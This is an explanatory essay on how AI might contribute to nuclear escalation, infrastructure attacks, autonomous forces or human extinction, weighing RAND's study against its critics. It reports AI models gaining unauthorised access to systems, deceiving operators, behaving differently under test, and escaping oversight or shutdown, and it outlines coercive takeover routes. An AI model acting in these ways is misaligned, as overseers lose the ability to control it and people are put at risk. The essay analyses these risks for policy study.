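# What present-day AI can and cannot do in catastrophic military scenarios: nuclear escalation, leaders' communications, infrastructure and autonomous forces

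## Four scenarios and how AI capability is judged against them

Public debate about AI and military catastrophe centres on four scenarios, in which AI contributes to the use of nuclear weapons, gets into national leaders' private communications, takes control of power grids and other critical infrastructure, or builds and runs an armed force that needs few or no soldiers. AI systems of late 2026 already help people with parts of each scenario, but no public evidence shows a system carrying out a whole one. People who accept both points still disagree, mostly about how much the missing capabilities matter and how long AI will lack them.

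Much of the argument concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A single frontier model can write code, read images and operate software, whereas older military automation does one job, such as tracking an object on radar. Developers usually run frontier models on their own computers, where they can watch for misuse and refuse requests. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run it without the developer's oversight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with more than 100 contributors, notes that nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release and that users can remove its safeguards more easily.

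### What each scenario requires

Nuclear escalation involves nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, links, procedures and people through which a state detects an attack and orders nuclear use. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes the American early-warning systems as semi-automated, with machines detecting and tracking possible missile launches and human operators interpreting the data. AI could combine satellite, radar and intelligence data faster than analysts can, but deciding whether a launch is a real threat is harder because it depends on the political and military context. The scenario includes both tactical nuclear use, which strikes forces on or near a battlefield, and strategic use, which strikes an enemy's homeland, cities or nuclear arsenal.

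Access to leaders' communications can mean reading their messages or sending false ones in their name. Reading them gives an intruder intelligence, perhaps for months. To change the course of a crisis, an intruder needs to send a message that the recipient believes and acts on before anyone checks it through another channel. A minister's messaging account and the protected links that carry a nuclear order are different targets, so success against one is weak evidence that an attacker could succeed against the other.

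Power, water and fuel networks depend on industrial control systems, the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and breakers. To cause a catastrophe, an attacker would have to take control of this equipment and do damage that lasts longer than engineers normally take to restore service. A break-in to a utility's office computers may expose customer records without affecting the equipment.

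An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A force of them would need control software, many machines that work together and an industry to build and repair them. Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models, has tested the software part in simulation. Its *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) cautions that access to materials and manufacturing equipment still limits what a group can build. Engineers grade the maturity of a technology by its Technology Readiness Level, from 1 (basic principle) to 9 (proven in use), and code that has worked only in simulation is still far from level 9. A related political fear is the AI-enabled coup, in which a small group seizes state power with AI in place of the human supporters it would otherwise need.

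In every scenario AI would do part of the work and would depend on something else for the rest.

| Scenario | What AI would have to do | What people or machines would have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear escalation | Either issue a launch order that NC3 accepts, or give leaders a false or overconfident picture during a crisis | The weapons, the authority to launch, or a leader who trusts the output |
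| Leaders' communications | Get into a protected account or link, stay unnoticed, sort the contents, and produce messages that pass as genuine | A choice of target, a use for the material, a recipient who acts without checking |
| Critical infrastructure | Reach industrial control systems, understand an unfamiliar physical process, cause damage that outlasts repair | A route to the equipment, gaps in its defences and, so far, usually a person who picks the target |
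| Autonomous armed force | Write reliable control software, recognise targets in poor conditions, coordinate many machines, plan supply | Factories, munitions, fuel and repair; in a coup, regular forces that stand aside |

### Acting alone, helping and misleading

AI could act alone in these scenarios, help a person who means harm, or mislead a person who does not. Debate often confuses these roles. Two articles are both about people making bad decisions when AI is involved, though their titles seem to contradict each other. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026) rejects the idea that governments will hand launch decisions to machines, but holds that AI makes humans more likely to start a nuclear war. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026), the psychologist Paul Slovic and the security scholar Herbert Lin argue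 that present systems could amplify leaders' blind spots, flood them with information and speed up escalation.

Acting alone takes the most ability. An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to take a series of actions towards a goal, with little or no human input between steps. For example, an agent asked to repair a faulty program reads the code, edits it, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures this ability as a time horizon, meaning how long a human expert would need for tasks that an agent completes half the time. Since May 2026 METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In September Anthropic announced that Claude had worked largely on its own for 11 days to write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

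"Loss of control" means that an AI system operates outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for this, based on evidence up to December 2025. Anthropic has since assessed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real third-party systems. These incidents fall far short of a military catastrophe, but they are actual cases of AI systems acting without authorisation.

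AI's help to people who mean harm is easier to document. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cyber operations in which AI agents did much of the work while humans set the targets and reviewed the stolen material. The relevant measure is uplift, which is how much more a person or group can do with AI than with their other means. The same model may greatly expand what a lone criminal can do but add little for an intelligence service that already employs experts. A state can still gain a lot if it has more data than its analysts can read.

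Misleading someone takes the least ability. A plausible error is enough if the recipient has automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. On 28 February 2026, the opening day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, an American strike hit an elementary school in the town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Agahi treats the strike as a case of AI-assisted assessment that people did not adequately verify. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) traces the error to a military record that nobody had adequately updated after the site changed. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays Bloomberg's account of an unreleased Pentagon review, in which investigators listed old satellite imagery, staff cuts and overreliance on AI among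 the causes.

None of these accounts suggests that anyone meant to hit a school, or that the AI had any aim of its own. So a finding that AI is too weak to act alone would not show that it is safe in this role. Better systems might even increase the danger for a while, if a long run of good answers leads operators to stop checking.

### From one blackout to extinction

Arguments about these scenarios also slide between sizes of outcome. One nuclear detonation or one regional blackout would be a disaster that most of the country survives. A war or a coup is larger, and human extinction is larger again by a distance that is easy to lose sight of. (RAND, an American research institute, has studied extinction as a question of its own.)

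Moving up this scale takes more than repeating the same act. A single tactical detonation grows into a nuclear war only if leaders on both sides keep choosing to escalate. A blackout leads to war only if a government blames another state and strikes back. Extinction would require killing everyone who survived the first disaster, including people in places that no military has a reason to attack. A coup fits the scale badly because it could kill few people and still put a country under one group's control for decades.

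Evidence about catastrophes of one size is a poor guide to larger ones. After Minab, it is hard to deny that an AI-assisted error can kill many people in a conventional war, but it is still an open question whether such an error would get past the checks around nuclear weapons.

### What the evidence can show

Most published figures come from laboratory tests. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists the common formats. Some are sets of questions with known answers. Others put an AI agent in a cyber range, a simulated computer network where testers can run attacks safely. Uplift studies compare people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet. Of these formats, only uplift studies directly measure how much a model helps people. Anthropic acknowledges that its own tests of targeting and weapons software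 do not measure uplift directly.

A test can understate what a model can do. The UK AI Security Institute often cannot retrain a model for the task, does not give it the maximum computing time and does not always build special tools around it. A determined state might do all three. Bengio and colleagues add that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a dangerous ability could go undetected.

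Tests also overstate ability. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria that a program can score. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when graders judge the whole result. Results in one field transfer poorly to another. In a staff note, METR (2026) reported time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software work. Work in a control room or on a battlefield differs even more from the test tasks.

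The success rate an AI needs depends on the scenario. An intruder who can easily retry may need only one success in twenty attempts, while a system that screens missile warnings has to be right almost every time. METR gives no time horizon for 99% reliability because estimating one accurately would require many more tasks.

Simulations differ from the physical world. In Anthropic's drone tests, the plain computer graphics made some of the work easier than it would be in reality and some of it harder. The company calls the results "a floor rather than a ceiling" because the models had no internet access and no human partner reading the flight data. The results seem to be a floor for the software a person could write with the same model and ordinary help, but this is less obvious for a working weapon. The testers accept that nothing replaces trials in hardware.

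Nuclear crises are harder to simulate than drone flights. As AI Frontiers notes, no data exist from which a model could learn how a nuclear war goes. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) names the difference between peacetime and crisis data as a key obstacle to ensuring that AI is safe for nuclear decisions. Researchers who have language models play the leaders in an invented crisis learn how those models choose under the rules of that game, but not how a cabinet would treat the same models' advice.

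When a developer catches misuse, the case shows that someone found the model worth using for a harmful purpose. Anthropic's cases come from operations that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The company warns that they "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable examples it found, so they can't be used to estimate how often misuse happens. They also leave out operators whom Anthropic missed and people who run open-weight models on their own hardware, where no developer is watching. Some details come only from the intruders, such as a criminal group's claim that it could control the charging current of electric-car chargers in customers' homes. Apart from one case of illicit distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs), all the cases involved models less capable than Fable and Mythos, Anthropic's most capable models.

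Evidence from war is realistic but hard to interpret. US forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks of the Iran war, according to AI Frontiers, and AI helped them analyse potential targets. The number is a rough indication of how far a military will rely on such systems under pressure, but it doesn't show how many strikes would have gone wrong without them. Even for Minab, the public knows the Pentagon's findings only through officials who spoke to journalists, and an out-of-date record could have misled human analysts too.

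Some questions cannot be tested, such as whether a government would ever give a machine the authority to launch. They depend on expert judgement, and experts disagree. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, from September 2026, describes AI as already being integrated into nuclear systems without the safety frameworks to manage it. AI Frontiers cites a study's forecast that AI will have no material impact on nuclear command and control. Much of the information that would settle the matter is secret, so outsiders have to rely more on arguments than on facts.

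The date of a result matters as much as its kind. At the end of 2025 the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. By the spring of 2026 it was reporting a doubling every few months and said that the rate had sped up. The best models now can almost certainly complete a task that a model completed in 2025, but only a new test can show whether they can complete one that it failed.

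## The case that AI cannot get past existing barriers

The existing barriers lie mostly outside the model, so better test scores do not remove them. A model that passes a harder test still has no authority to launch a missile, no factory and no staff to keep its power supply running. The fullest statement of this view is *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon published at RAND in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, also explained it to general readers in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, an essay in Scientific American.

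### A hypothesis the authors tried to break

Forecasters had often put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 between 0 and 10 percent. The RAND team doubted that such figures were much use to policymakers, so they instead tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They expected it to hold because people are adaptable, numerous and spread across almost the whole planet. They tried to refute it by examining scenarios involving nuclear weapons, pathogens and geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate on a large scale). In each case they considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would want to.

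That approach concedes a lot to people who fear AI, since it assumes that the AI is hostile and considers only what would stop it. But the hypothesis is also hard to refute, because the word "conclusively" means that a scenario that only might work does not disprove it. Extinction also means the end of the species, not just of civilisation. In Scientific American, Vermeer estimates that a few thousand survivors could eventually revive humanity. A disaster that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, well above that threshold. A war that killed half the world's population, about four billion people, would not come close to refuting the hypothesis.

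### The nuclear analysis

The team considered three ways AI might lead to the use of nuclear weapons. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the team's descriptions of them at length.

AI models could enter the chain of nuclear decisions if a government chose to put them there, so this barrier is political. AI Frontiers argues that governments are unlikely ever to make that choice. It cites the US defence act for fiscal year 2025 and a November 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or carrying out a nuclear launch. Leaders also have a self-interested reason not to delegate the decision, because they would give up control over the most consequential act a state can take and gain little except speed.

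AI could also deceive the people who hold the authority. RAND distinguishes "soft" disinformation, such as messages that persuade leaders that an enemy leaves them no choice but to strike, from "hard" disinformation, which is manipulated technical data or signals. In both cases a person still gives the order, so the deception has to convince that person, and often advisers too, before anyone checks it against an independent source. False data from one sensor, for example, would have to match what the other sensors showed.

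The remaining possibility is that an AI takes control of nuclear systems without permission. The RAND team connects this with a future in which nuclear safeguards have weakened. Even then, they expect an AI to reach weapons-related systems through computer connections rather than physically. Any step a person must carry out by hand would therefore remain a barrier.

They could find "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction". Because this conclusion is about extinction, the argument also covers what would happen after a launch. Vermeer supposes that an AI somehow fires all of the more than 12,000 warheads held by the nine nuclear-armed states. People are too dispersed for the explosions to reach everyone. Even strikes on the places with the most material to burn would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. There are also too few warheads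 to irradiate all the world's usable farmland. Vermeer concludes that the war would be cataclysmic but that some people would probably survive and might rebuild.

This last step concerns the physical effects of the weapons, so it would hold even if humans launched every warhead. The nuclear finding therefore combines the claim that AI faces obstacles to causing a launch with the claim that a launch would not kill everyone. The second claim alone would rule out extinction, even if the obstacles to a launch turned out to be weak.

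On the other two threats, the RAND researchers could not rule out extinction by an engineered pandemic, and they judged geoengineering a true extinction threat. They called the geoengineering result a "potential falsification" of their hypothesis, although it was unclear to them how AI would be instrumental in it. Vermeer's summary is that it would be very hard for AI to kill everyone but not completely impossible, so the study is not proof that AI cannot cause extinction.

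### Four capabilities

The team drew on the three cases to list four things an AI would need to threaten extinction. Vermeer argues that the attempt would fail if any one of them were missing. The last column of the table applies the list to a smaller catastrophe, which was not the subject of RAND's study.

| What the AI would need | Why extinction requires it | Does a nuclear war that kills millions require it? |
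|---|---|---|
| The objective of causing extinction | Some people would survive the first disaster, and the AI would have to pursue them | No. Leaders can start a war by mistake |
| Control of key physical systems | The harm has to come from real equipment, such as launch systems or chemical plants | Only if the AI launches the weapons itself |
| The ability to keep running without human maintainers | Power and data centres would fail as people died | No. The war could end before they failed |
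| The ability to persuade or deceive people and avoid detection | People who noticed the plan would stop it | Not always. An ordinary error can also mislead a leader |

Much of the strength of the sceptical case comes from an AI needing all four capabilities at once. If, purely for illustration, each had an independent one-in-ten chance of appearing, the chance of all four would be one in ten thousand. But the chances are probably not independent. An AI that planned well enough to deceive its operators for months would probably also be better at getting access to equipment, so the real odds could be much higher than multiplying the separate chances would give. Vermeer accepts that somebody could build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps without intending to.

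RAND's requirement that an AI have extinction as its objective is the one most open to dispute. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that catastrophic risk requires no explicit intention to harm humanity. It can also arise from harmful human use, failures inside organisations, or competition that pushes developers to deploy systems too early. But the paper counts irreversible collapse and permanent human disempowerment as catastrophes alongside extinction, while RAND's requirement applies only to extinction, so the two disagree less than they appear to. Extinction would require further action against communities that had cut themselves off. An AI with a different goal might take that action if survivors were in its way, so "objective" may be too narrow a word, though a pure accident would probably leave survivors.

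Governments could also use the list as a set of risk indicators. They could watch for AI systems that control launch equipment or large chemical plants, data centres and power stations that run for long periods without staff, and models that succeed in hiding their actions from their operators. Some of these signs would be easy to see, such as an unstaffed power industry, which nobody could build in secret. An objective of harming people would be much harder to detect, because a model with that objective and the ability to deceive people would have a reason to hide it. When Vermeer wrote in 2025, developers were already trying to build more autonomous AI and had observed models capable of scheming and deception.

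### A nuclear war that falls short of extinction

As the table shows, RAND's conclusion covers little of the risk of nuclear war. A misled leader could order a strike that killed millions even if the AI involved had no hostile aim, controlled no weapons and could not survive the consequences. The remaining barriers would be the leader's judgement and the checks around it, neither of which is among the four capabilities.

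RAND seems to have taken this danger seriously. The month after RAND's report, the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on threats to human survival, published a rebuttal titled *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025). According to the rebuttal, RAND treated two of the three nuclear routes, deception and unauthorised control, as serious risks. On this reading, RAND did not list them as extinction threats because it judged that "a single nuclear winter is unlikely to be an extinction risk". The Observatory calls that "hardly comforting", and it is right that the finding offers no comfort about nuclear war. A reader who commented under the rebuttal replied, also fairly, that RAND had chosen to study extinction and had not tried to reassure anyone about lesser catastrophes.

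Even the judgement about survival is disputed. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) reports a Lancet study that names malicious use of AI and nuclear war as extinction threats this century but rates the likelihood of each as low. Any disagreement with RAND over nuclear war is about what would happen to the survivors, so learning more about AI would not resolve it.

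RAND's finding also applies to nuclear weapons used alone. RAND accepts that several threats together would be more likely to cause extinction than any one alone, and that a much smaller population living in a collapsed society would be far more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe. A nuclear war could therefore contribute to extinction without causing it directly. This may be why Vermeer, who argued that nuclear weapons would not wipe out humanity, still recommends cutting their number to reduce extinction risk.

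### Methods nobody has imagined

RAND's team searched for scenarios involving threats that people already understand. The Existential Risk Observatory objects that the team gave no reason why a future AI would limit itself to those threats. A superintelligence would by definition be much smarter than the people trying to predict it, so their failure to find a workable plan would be weak evidence that it couldn't find one.

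The objection is valid in one respect, since three cases cannot establish a hypothesis about every possible scenario. But somebody could respond to any barrier by saying that a clever enough machine would find an unknown way past it, and no evidence could count against that response. The same commenter argued that even a rogue AI would have a limited set of tools and that critics should first name a strategy it could use. Without at least an outline of such a strategy, the objection is a reason to be less confident in RAND's conclusion but does not show that the danger is large. The Existential Risk Observatory concedes part of this, calling its own scenarios speculative and saying that calculation could do little to prove or disprove them.

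For nuclear war the dispute matters less than it does for extinction, because an objector can easily name a route. RAND's team named three.

The rebuttal's better argument does describe a route. Those who seize power rarely do it by killing everyone they mean to rule. In 1940 the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or roughly 0.01 percent of the population by the Existential Risk Observatory's calculation. An AI that gained control of humanity in a similar way could then cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. The rebuttal concludes that RAND set too strict a test by asking how an AI might kill everybody directly.

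A serious criticism of RAND's list of four capabilities is that AI might cause a loss of control without having all of them. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) says AI would first have to get much better at planning on its own over long periods, concealing what it does, escaping oversight, getting into real-world systems and withstanding attempts to switch it off. This list overlaps with RAND's on deception and access but does not include an aim of extinction or independence from human maintainers. An AI in control of a living population could make people do the maintenance. Loss of control therefore looks easier to bring about than direct extermination, although Bengio and colleagues judged that AI could not yet cause it.

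The Rotterdam comparison is weaker than the point it illustrates. The Dutch surrendered to an army that had been fighting its way across their country for days, and the 0.01 percent leaves out those who died in that fighting. The bombing worked as a threat because the Germans could clearly repeat it and then occupy the cities. To get the same result, an AI would need aircraft and soldiers, or substitutes for them, so it would face the same barrier of access to physical systems. It might get around part of that barrier by persuading or paying people to act for it, as the Existential Risk Observatory suggests, but its success would then depend on how many people cooperated and for how long.

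The two sides also disagree about policy. Vermeer opposes shutting down AI development because people care a great deal about its benefits and should not give them up to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. The Existential Risk Observatory calls RAND's position "wait and see", which is a little unfair, since Vermeer supports AI safety research, better pandemic surveillance and limits on the most potent greenhouse gases. A stronger objection is that Vermeer weighs the benefits of AI against extinction alone. A nuclear war that killed hundreds of millions would be less terrible than extinction but, on RAND's own analysis, easier to cause. Including that risk would strengthen the case for restrictions, though perhaps not for a complete halt.

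### Barriers that could weaken

RAND wrote about "existing constraints", and the sceptical case depends on how long they last. Three of them could change, each in a different way.

Human authority over launch is a political choice. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *AI x Nuclear Command, Control, and Communication* (2025), four of the five major nuclear states have made political statements in favour of human control, but they have not agreed on what it means in practice. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, points out that the international consensus is not binding. AI Frontiers concedes that governments could change or ignore their laws on the matter. A government that feared losing its leaders in a first strike could change its policy quickly and in secret, without any technical advance, and outsiders might not find out until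 a crisis.

The barrier could also weaken while the formal rule stayed the same. Shanahan, a retired US lieutenant general, thinks the consensus on launch draws attention away from a harder problem, the spread of AI through the systems around the launch decision. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025), writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, warn that keeping a human in the loop may be necessary but not sufficient. A president who relies on AI for the warning and the list of options still gives the order, but with less of the independent judgement that made presidential authority a safeguard.

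Another barrier is that AI depends on people to maintain its infrastructure. In its pandemic case, RAND reasoned that once enough people had died, the infrastructure that AI "currently depends on" would almost certainly shut down. That would no longer hold if robots could repair power lines, replace failed computer parts and make more robots. The Existential Risk Observatory thinks generally capable robots may not be far off. Their spread would at least be visible, because it would take factories and large numbers of machines. This barrier protects against extinction but does very little to prevent smaller disasters, because after a coup or a limited war most technicians would still be alive, and whoever held power could order them back to work.

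The barrier of limited access to physical systems could weaken gradually as companies and armed forces connect AI to more of their equipment. Each connection may be sensible on its own. A utility might let an AI agent adjust its pumps to save electricity, and an army might let one route its supplies. No single decision would remove the barrier, and the people who made each one might never know how many others had been made. The need for factories, fuel and repairs would still limit what an AI could do with robot forces.

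## The case that the nuclear danger lies in people relying on AI

Shanahan's worry about the systems around the launch decision leads to a different view of the danger, in which AI can do harm without any authority to launch weapons, by changing what leaders see and how long they have to think about it. In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball, the association's director, warns that AI may distort both the information people use in nuclear decisions and the choices they consider.

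### From sensor to decision

A warning of nuclear attack usually starts when a satellite detects the heat of a rocket engine. Radars detect the missile some minutes later, after it rises above their horizon. Officers compare the satellite and radar data, judge whether the launch is real and where the missile is heading, and alert senior commanders, who brief the leader on possible responses. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and a missile from a submarine near the coast takes much less, so the leader may have only a few minutes to decide.

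At the sensor stage, AI has the fairly well-defined job of telling missiles from everything else. Agahi describes software that the American arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks, using an object's speed, shape and altitude. Software could also compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier launches, or recognise a failing sensor from odd patterns in its readings. Equipment faults have caused several nuclear false alarms. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip made American warning displays show Soviet missiles that did not exist. But AI may do badly on events unlike the examples it learned from, and an enemy could try to deceive it. Geist and Lohn's *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018) reports on three workshops that RAND held in 2017 with specialists in AI and nuclear security, many of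 whom worried that an opponent could hack even a very capable AI, corrupt its training data or manipulate its inputs.

The next stage is assessment, where officers work out what the detection means. AI could combine the sources quickly, but it could also hide a disagreement between them. An officer who sees five missiles on the satellite display and nothing on the radar knows something is wrong. If software has already merged the two into one confidence score, the officer may see only a fairly high number.

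Staff then prepare options. Kimball worries that commanders under pressure will get a machine-made list that leaves out creative, human-centred solutions. A leader might never see the option of telephoning the other side or waiting for the radar, even though nobody in the room had argued against it. Conventional forces are already moving towards generating options faster. In June, Tucker (2026) reported on one such tool in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*. The strategist Kenneth Payne has explored the separate question of whether an AI's own list would lean towards force by having language models play leaders in simulated crises.

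The danger at the moment of decision is automation bias. Kimball thinks leaders are vulnerable to it under stress, and AI systems often sound confident when they are wrong. A forged message could reach a leader at the same time and seem to confirm the machine's error.

AI could give leaders more time to decide, or less. If it finished an assessment in one minute instead of five, a leader would gain four minutes to think. But a government that expected its rival to move faster might use those minutes to respond sooner. The Nuclear Threat Initiative argues that once events move so fast that people need AI to keep up, it is no longer clear what meaningful human control would be.

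The best-known false alarm shows how much can depend on one person's doubts. On 26 September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when the computers reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The system gave the warning its highest reliability rating. Relations were very bad because Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that he expected a real attack to start with far more than five missiles, did not trust the new satellite system, and had no confirmation from ground radar. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket exhaust.

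Petrov could not order a launch, and the officers above him had checks of their own, so it goes too far to say that he single-handedly prevented a nuclear war. But he reached the right answer because of things outside the satellite data, including his distrust of a new and unproven system. An officer who had watched the same system give correct reports for ten years might well have passed the warning on.

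### Why most alarms would be false

Even a very accurate detector will give mostly false alarms if what it detects is rare enough. Suppose a classifier (software that sorts events into categories) catches 99.9 percent of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless events, and one event in a million is an attack. In a million events, it will almost certainly catch the one attack, but it will also flag about 1,000 harmless events, so only about one alarm in a thousand is real.

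The same result comes from Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence. The odds that an event is an attack, after an alarm, equal the odds beforehand multiplied by how much more often the classifier flags attacks than harmless events:

(1 / 999,999) × (0.999 / 0.001) = 1 / 1,001

An officer who hears that the system is "99.9 percent accurate" could easily think that an alarm is 99.9 percent likely to be real, when the true figure is about 0.1 percent. Detecting the few attacks that the system misses would hardly change that figure. A lower rate of false alarms, a second source of evidence or a reason to expect an attack would help more.

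| Situation | Chance that an attack is under way |
|---|---|
| One classifier raises an alarm | About 0.1 percent |
| One classifier with a tenth as many false alarms raises an alarm | About 1 percent |
| Two classifiers with the original error rates and unrelated errors both raise an alarm | About 50 percent |
| Three such classifiers all raise an alarm | About 99.9 percent |
| Two classifiers that always make the same mistakes both raise an alarm | About 0.1 percent |
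| One classifier raises an alarm in a crisis, when one event in a thousand is an attack | 50 percent |

A second sensor is valuable because it fails in different ways from the first. Sunlight on clouds can fool a satellite that looks for heat, but it does not produce a radar echo. If one AI model interpreted both feeds, a flaw in that model could make both readings wrong at once, and officers would think they had two independent confirmations when they had only one.

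Political context matters because it determines how likely an attack was before the alarm. A lone alarm should convince nobody in calm times, but it might reasonably worry leaders in a severe crisis, when a mistake would also do the most damage. If faulty AI-assisted intelligence had led them to think the enemy was preparing to strike, they would be more likely to believe a false warning from the sensors.

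These numbers are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones properly. No state has launched a nuclear attack on another nuclear-armed state, so there are no real attacks against which to check the 99.9 percent. The calculation applies to any detector, including the Soviet one of 1983 and a human analyst. It counts against AI only if AI would also weaken the other checks, for instance by merging the sources or making officers less willing to doubt them.

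### Fear for the deterrent

AI could also make nuclear war more likely without a false alarm. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side believing that enough of its weapons would survive a first strike to retaliate. States protect this second-strike force by hiding it, mostly in submarines and on mobile missile launchers on land. If AI could find these submarines and launchers by searching satellite images, underwater sound and intercepted signals, an enemy might hope to destroy them all at once.

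A state that feared this could respond in several ways, most of them dangerous. It could build more weapons, keep them on higher alert, let local commanders fire them, or plan to launch as soon as it received warning of an attack. Launching on warning would leave much less time to discover that an alarm was false.

Geist and Lohn point out that rivals need only believe that such a tracking system works. They add that a nearly effective system might be more dangerous than one that already works. They don't explain why in detail, but one plausible reason is that the side with it might be tempted to gamble on it, while the other side would still have weapons and a reason to use them early.

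Geist and Lohn's main historical example is a Russian nuclear-powered torpedo, then called Status-6, which Russian television revealed in 2015 in what looked like a deliberate leak. It was meant to cross an ocean largely on its own and destroy coastal targets after an American first strike. Geist and Lohn read it as a sign that Russian leaders already worried about whether their retaliatory forces would survive. American missile defences and precision weapons in general caused that worry, so the example shows how a state behaves when it fears for its deterrent but provides little evidence of what AI can find.

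At the RAND workshops in 2017, a group made up mostly of nuclear specialists concluded that AI could make it possible to track and target hidden launchers. Another group, which included a prominent AI researcher, disagreed because the defender could learn to fool the software. Participants at a later workshop suggested attacking the sensors and communications that the software needs. AI has improved greatly since then, but no state has publicly demonstrated that it can track all of a rival's submarines or mobile missiles.

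A disarming strike would have to be extremely reliable. If a country had 20 launchers and an attacker had a 90 percent chance of finding and destroying each, independently of the others, the attacker would have about a 12 percent chance of destroying them all. Even at 99 percent, there would be a nearly one in five chance that at least one launcher survived, and a single launcher could destroy a city.

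In the little public data on military image recognition, accuracy falls far short of that standard. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites figures from 2024 in which Maven, the Pentagon's main AI system for intelligence and targeting, identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Newer models would probably do better. The Iran war provides rougher evidence. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reported that after nearly nine months, Iran was still striking American forces in the region. Despite using AI heavily, the United States had not found and destroyed everything that Iran could strike with, although the war did not test a search for submarines.

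So the technical threat to second-strike forces looks weak for now, judging by public evidence. The danger that a nervous government will believe its forces are vulnerable is harder to dismiss, because its rival cannot easily prove that it lacks a secret capability.

### AI in nuclear systems in 2026

Little public information exists about nuclear systems, and it is easy to read too much into some of it. The clearest recent document is *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a request to companies from the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology. Proposals were due on 24 September 2026. DIU wants software that combines satellite images, radar, live video and classified reports into a continuously updated picture of space and missile threats. The software should show results within five seconds of the data arriving, and preferably within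 two.

Agahi discusses the project as part of nuclear early warning, but DIU doesn't mention nuclear forces in its description. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, places it in missile defence, where operators have to decide quickly how to use scarce and expensive interceptors. The two uses overlap, because a satellite that detects a launch for missile defence can also warn of a nuclear attack. DIU wants alerts that can go to an analyst who approves each step, to a person who only supervises, or straight into automated workflows, which will worry people who fear overreliance. It also asks for transparent reasoning, confidence scores and a record of where the data came from, which would help a sceptical officer. The request is for prototypes, so it is evidence of what the Pentagon wants rather than what it has in service.

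Accounts of the Pentagon's use of AI in nuclear operations seem to conflict. In the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), Kimball quotes the head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, as saying in March that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission". But in June Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judged that putting AI into nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis, conventional operations and office work. They named the cybersecurity of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) as one nuclear area where work continued.

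Both can be true. The Strategic Command statement is about analysing and interpreting large streams of data, which a headquarters can do with AI without connecting it to any weapon. The Nuclear Threat Initiative argues that this is how AI reaches nuclear decisions, through intelligence analysis, targeting support and cyber operations that nobody counts as nuclear. If so, the low priority of explicitly nuclear projects is only partly reassuring. It means that few people are trying to automate nuclear command, but it may also mean that few are checking how general-purpose tools affect it.

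Much less is public about other countries. Kimball writes that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to integrate AI into nuclear command and control, but outsiders have little evidence to check this for China or Russia. Some automation dates from the 1980s, when the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system for passing on launch orders if a nuclear strike had killed the leadership. Russian officers have since said that it still works. By most accounts, the system still involved people in a protected bunker.

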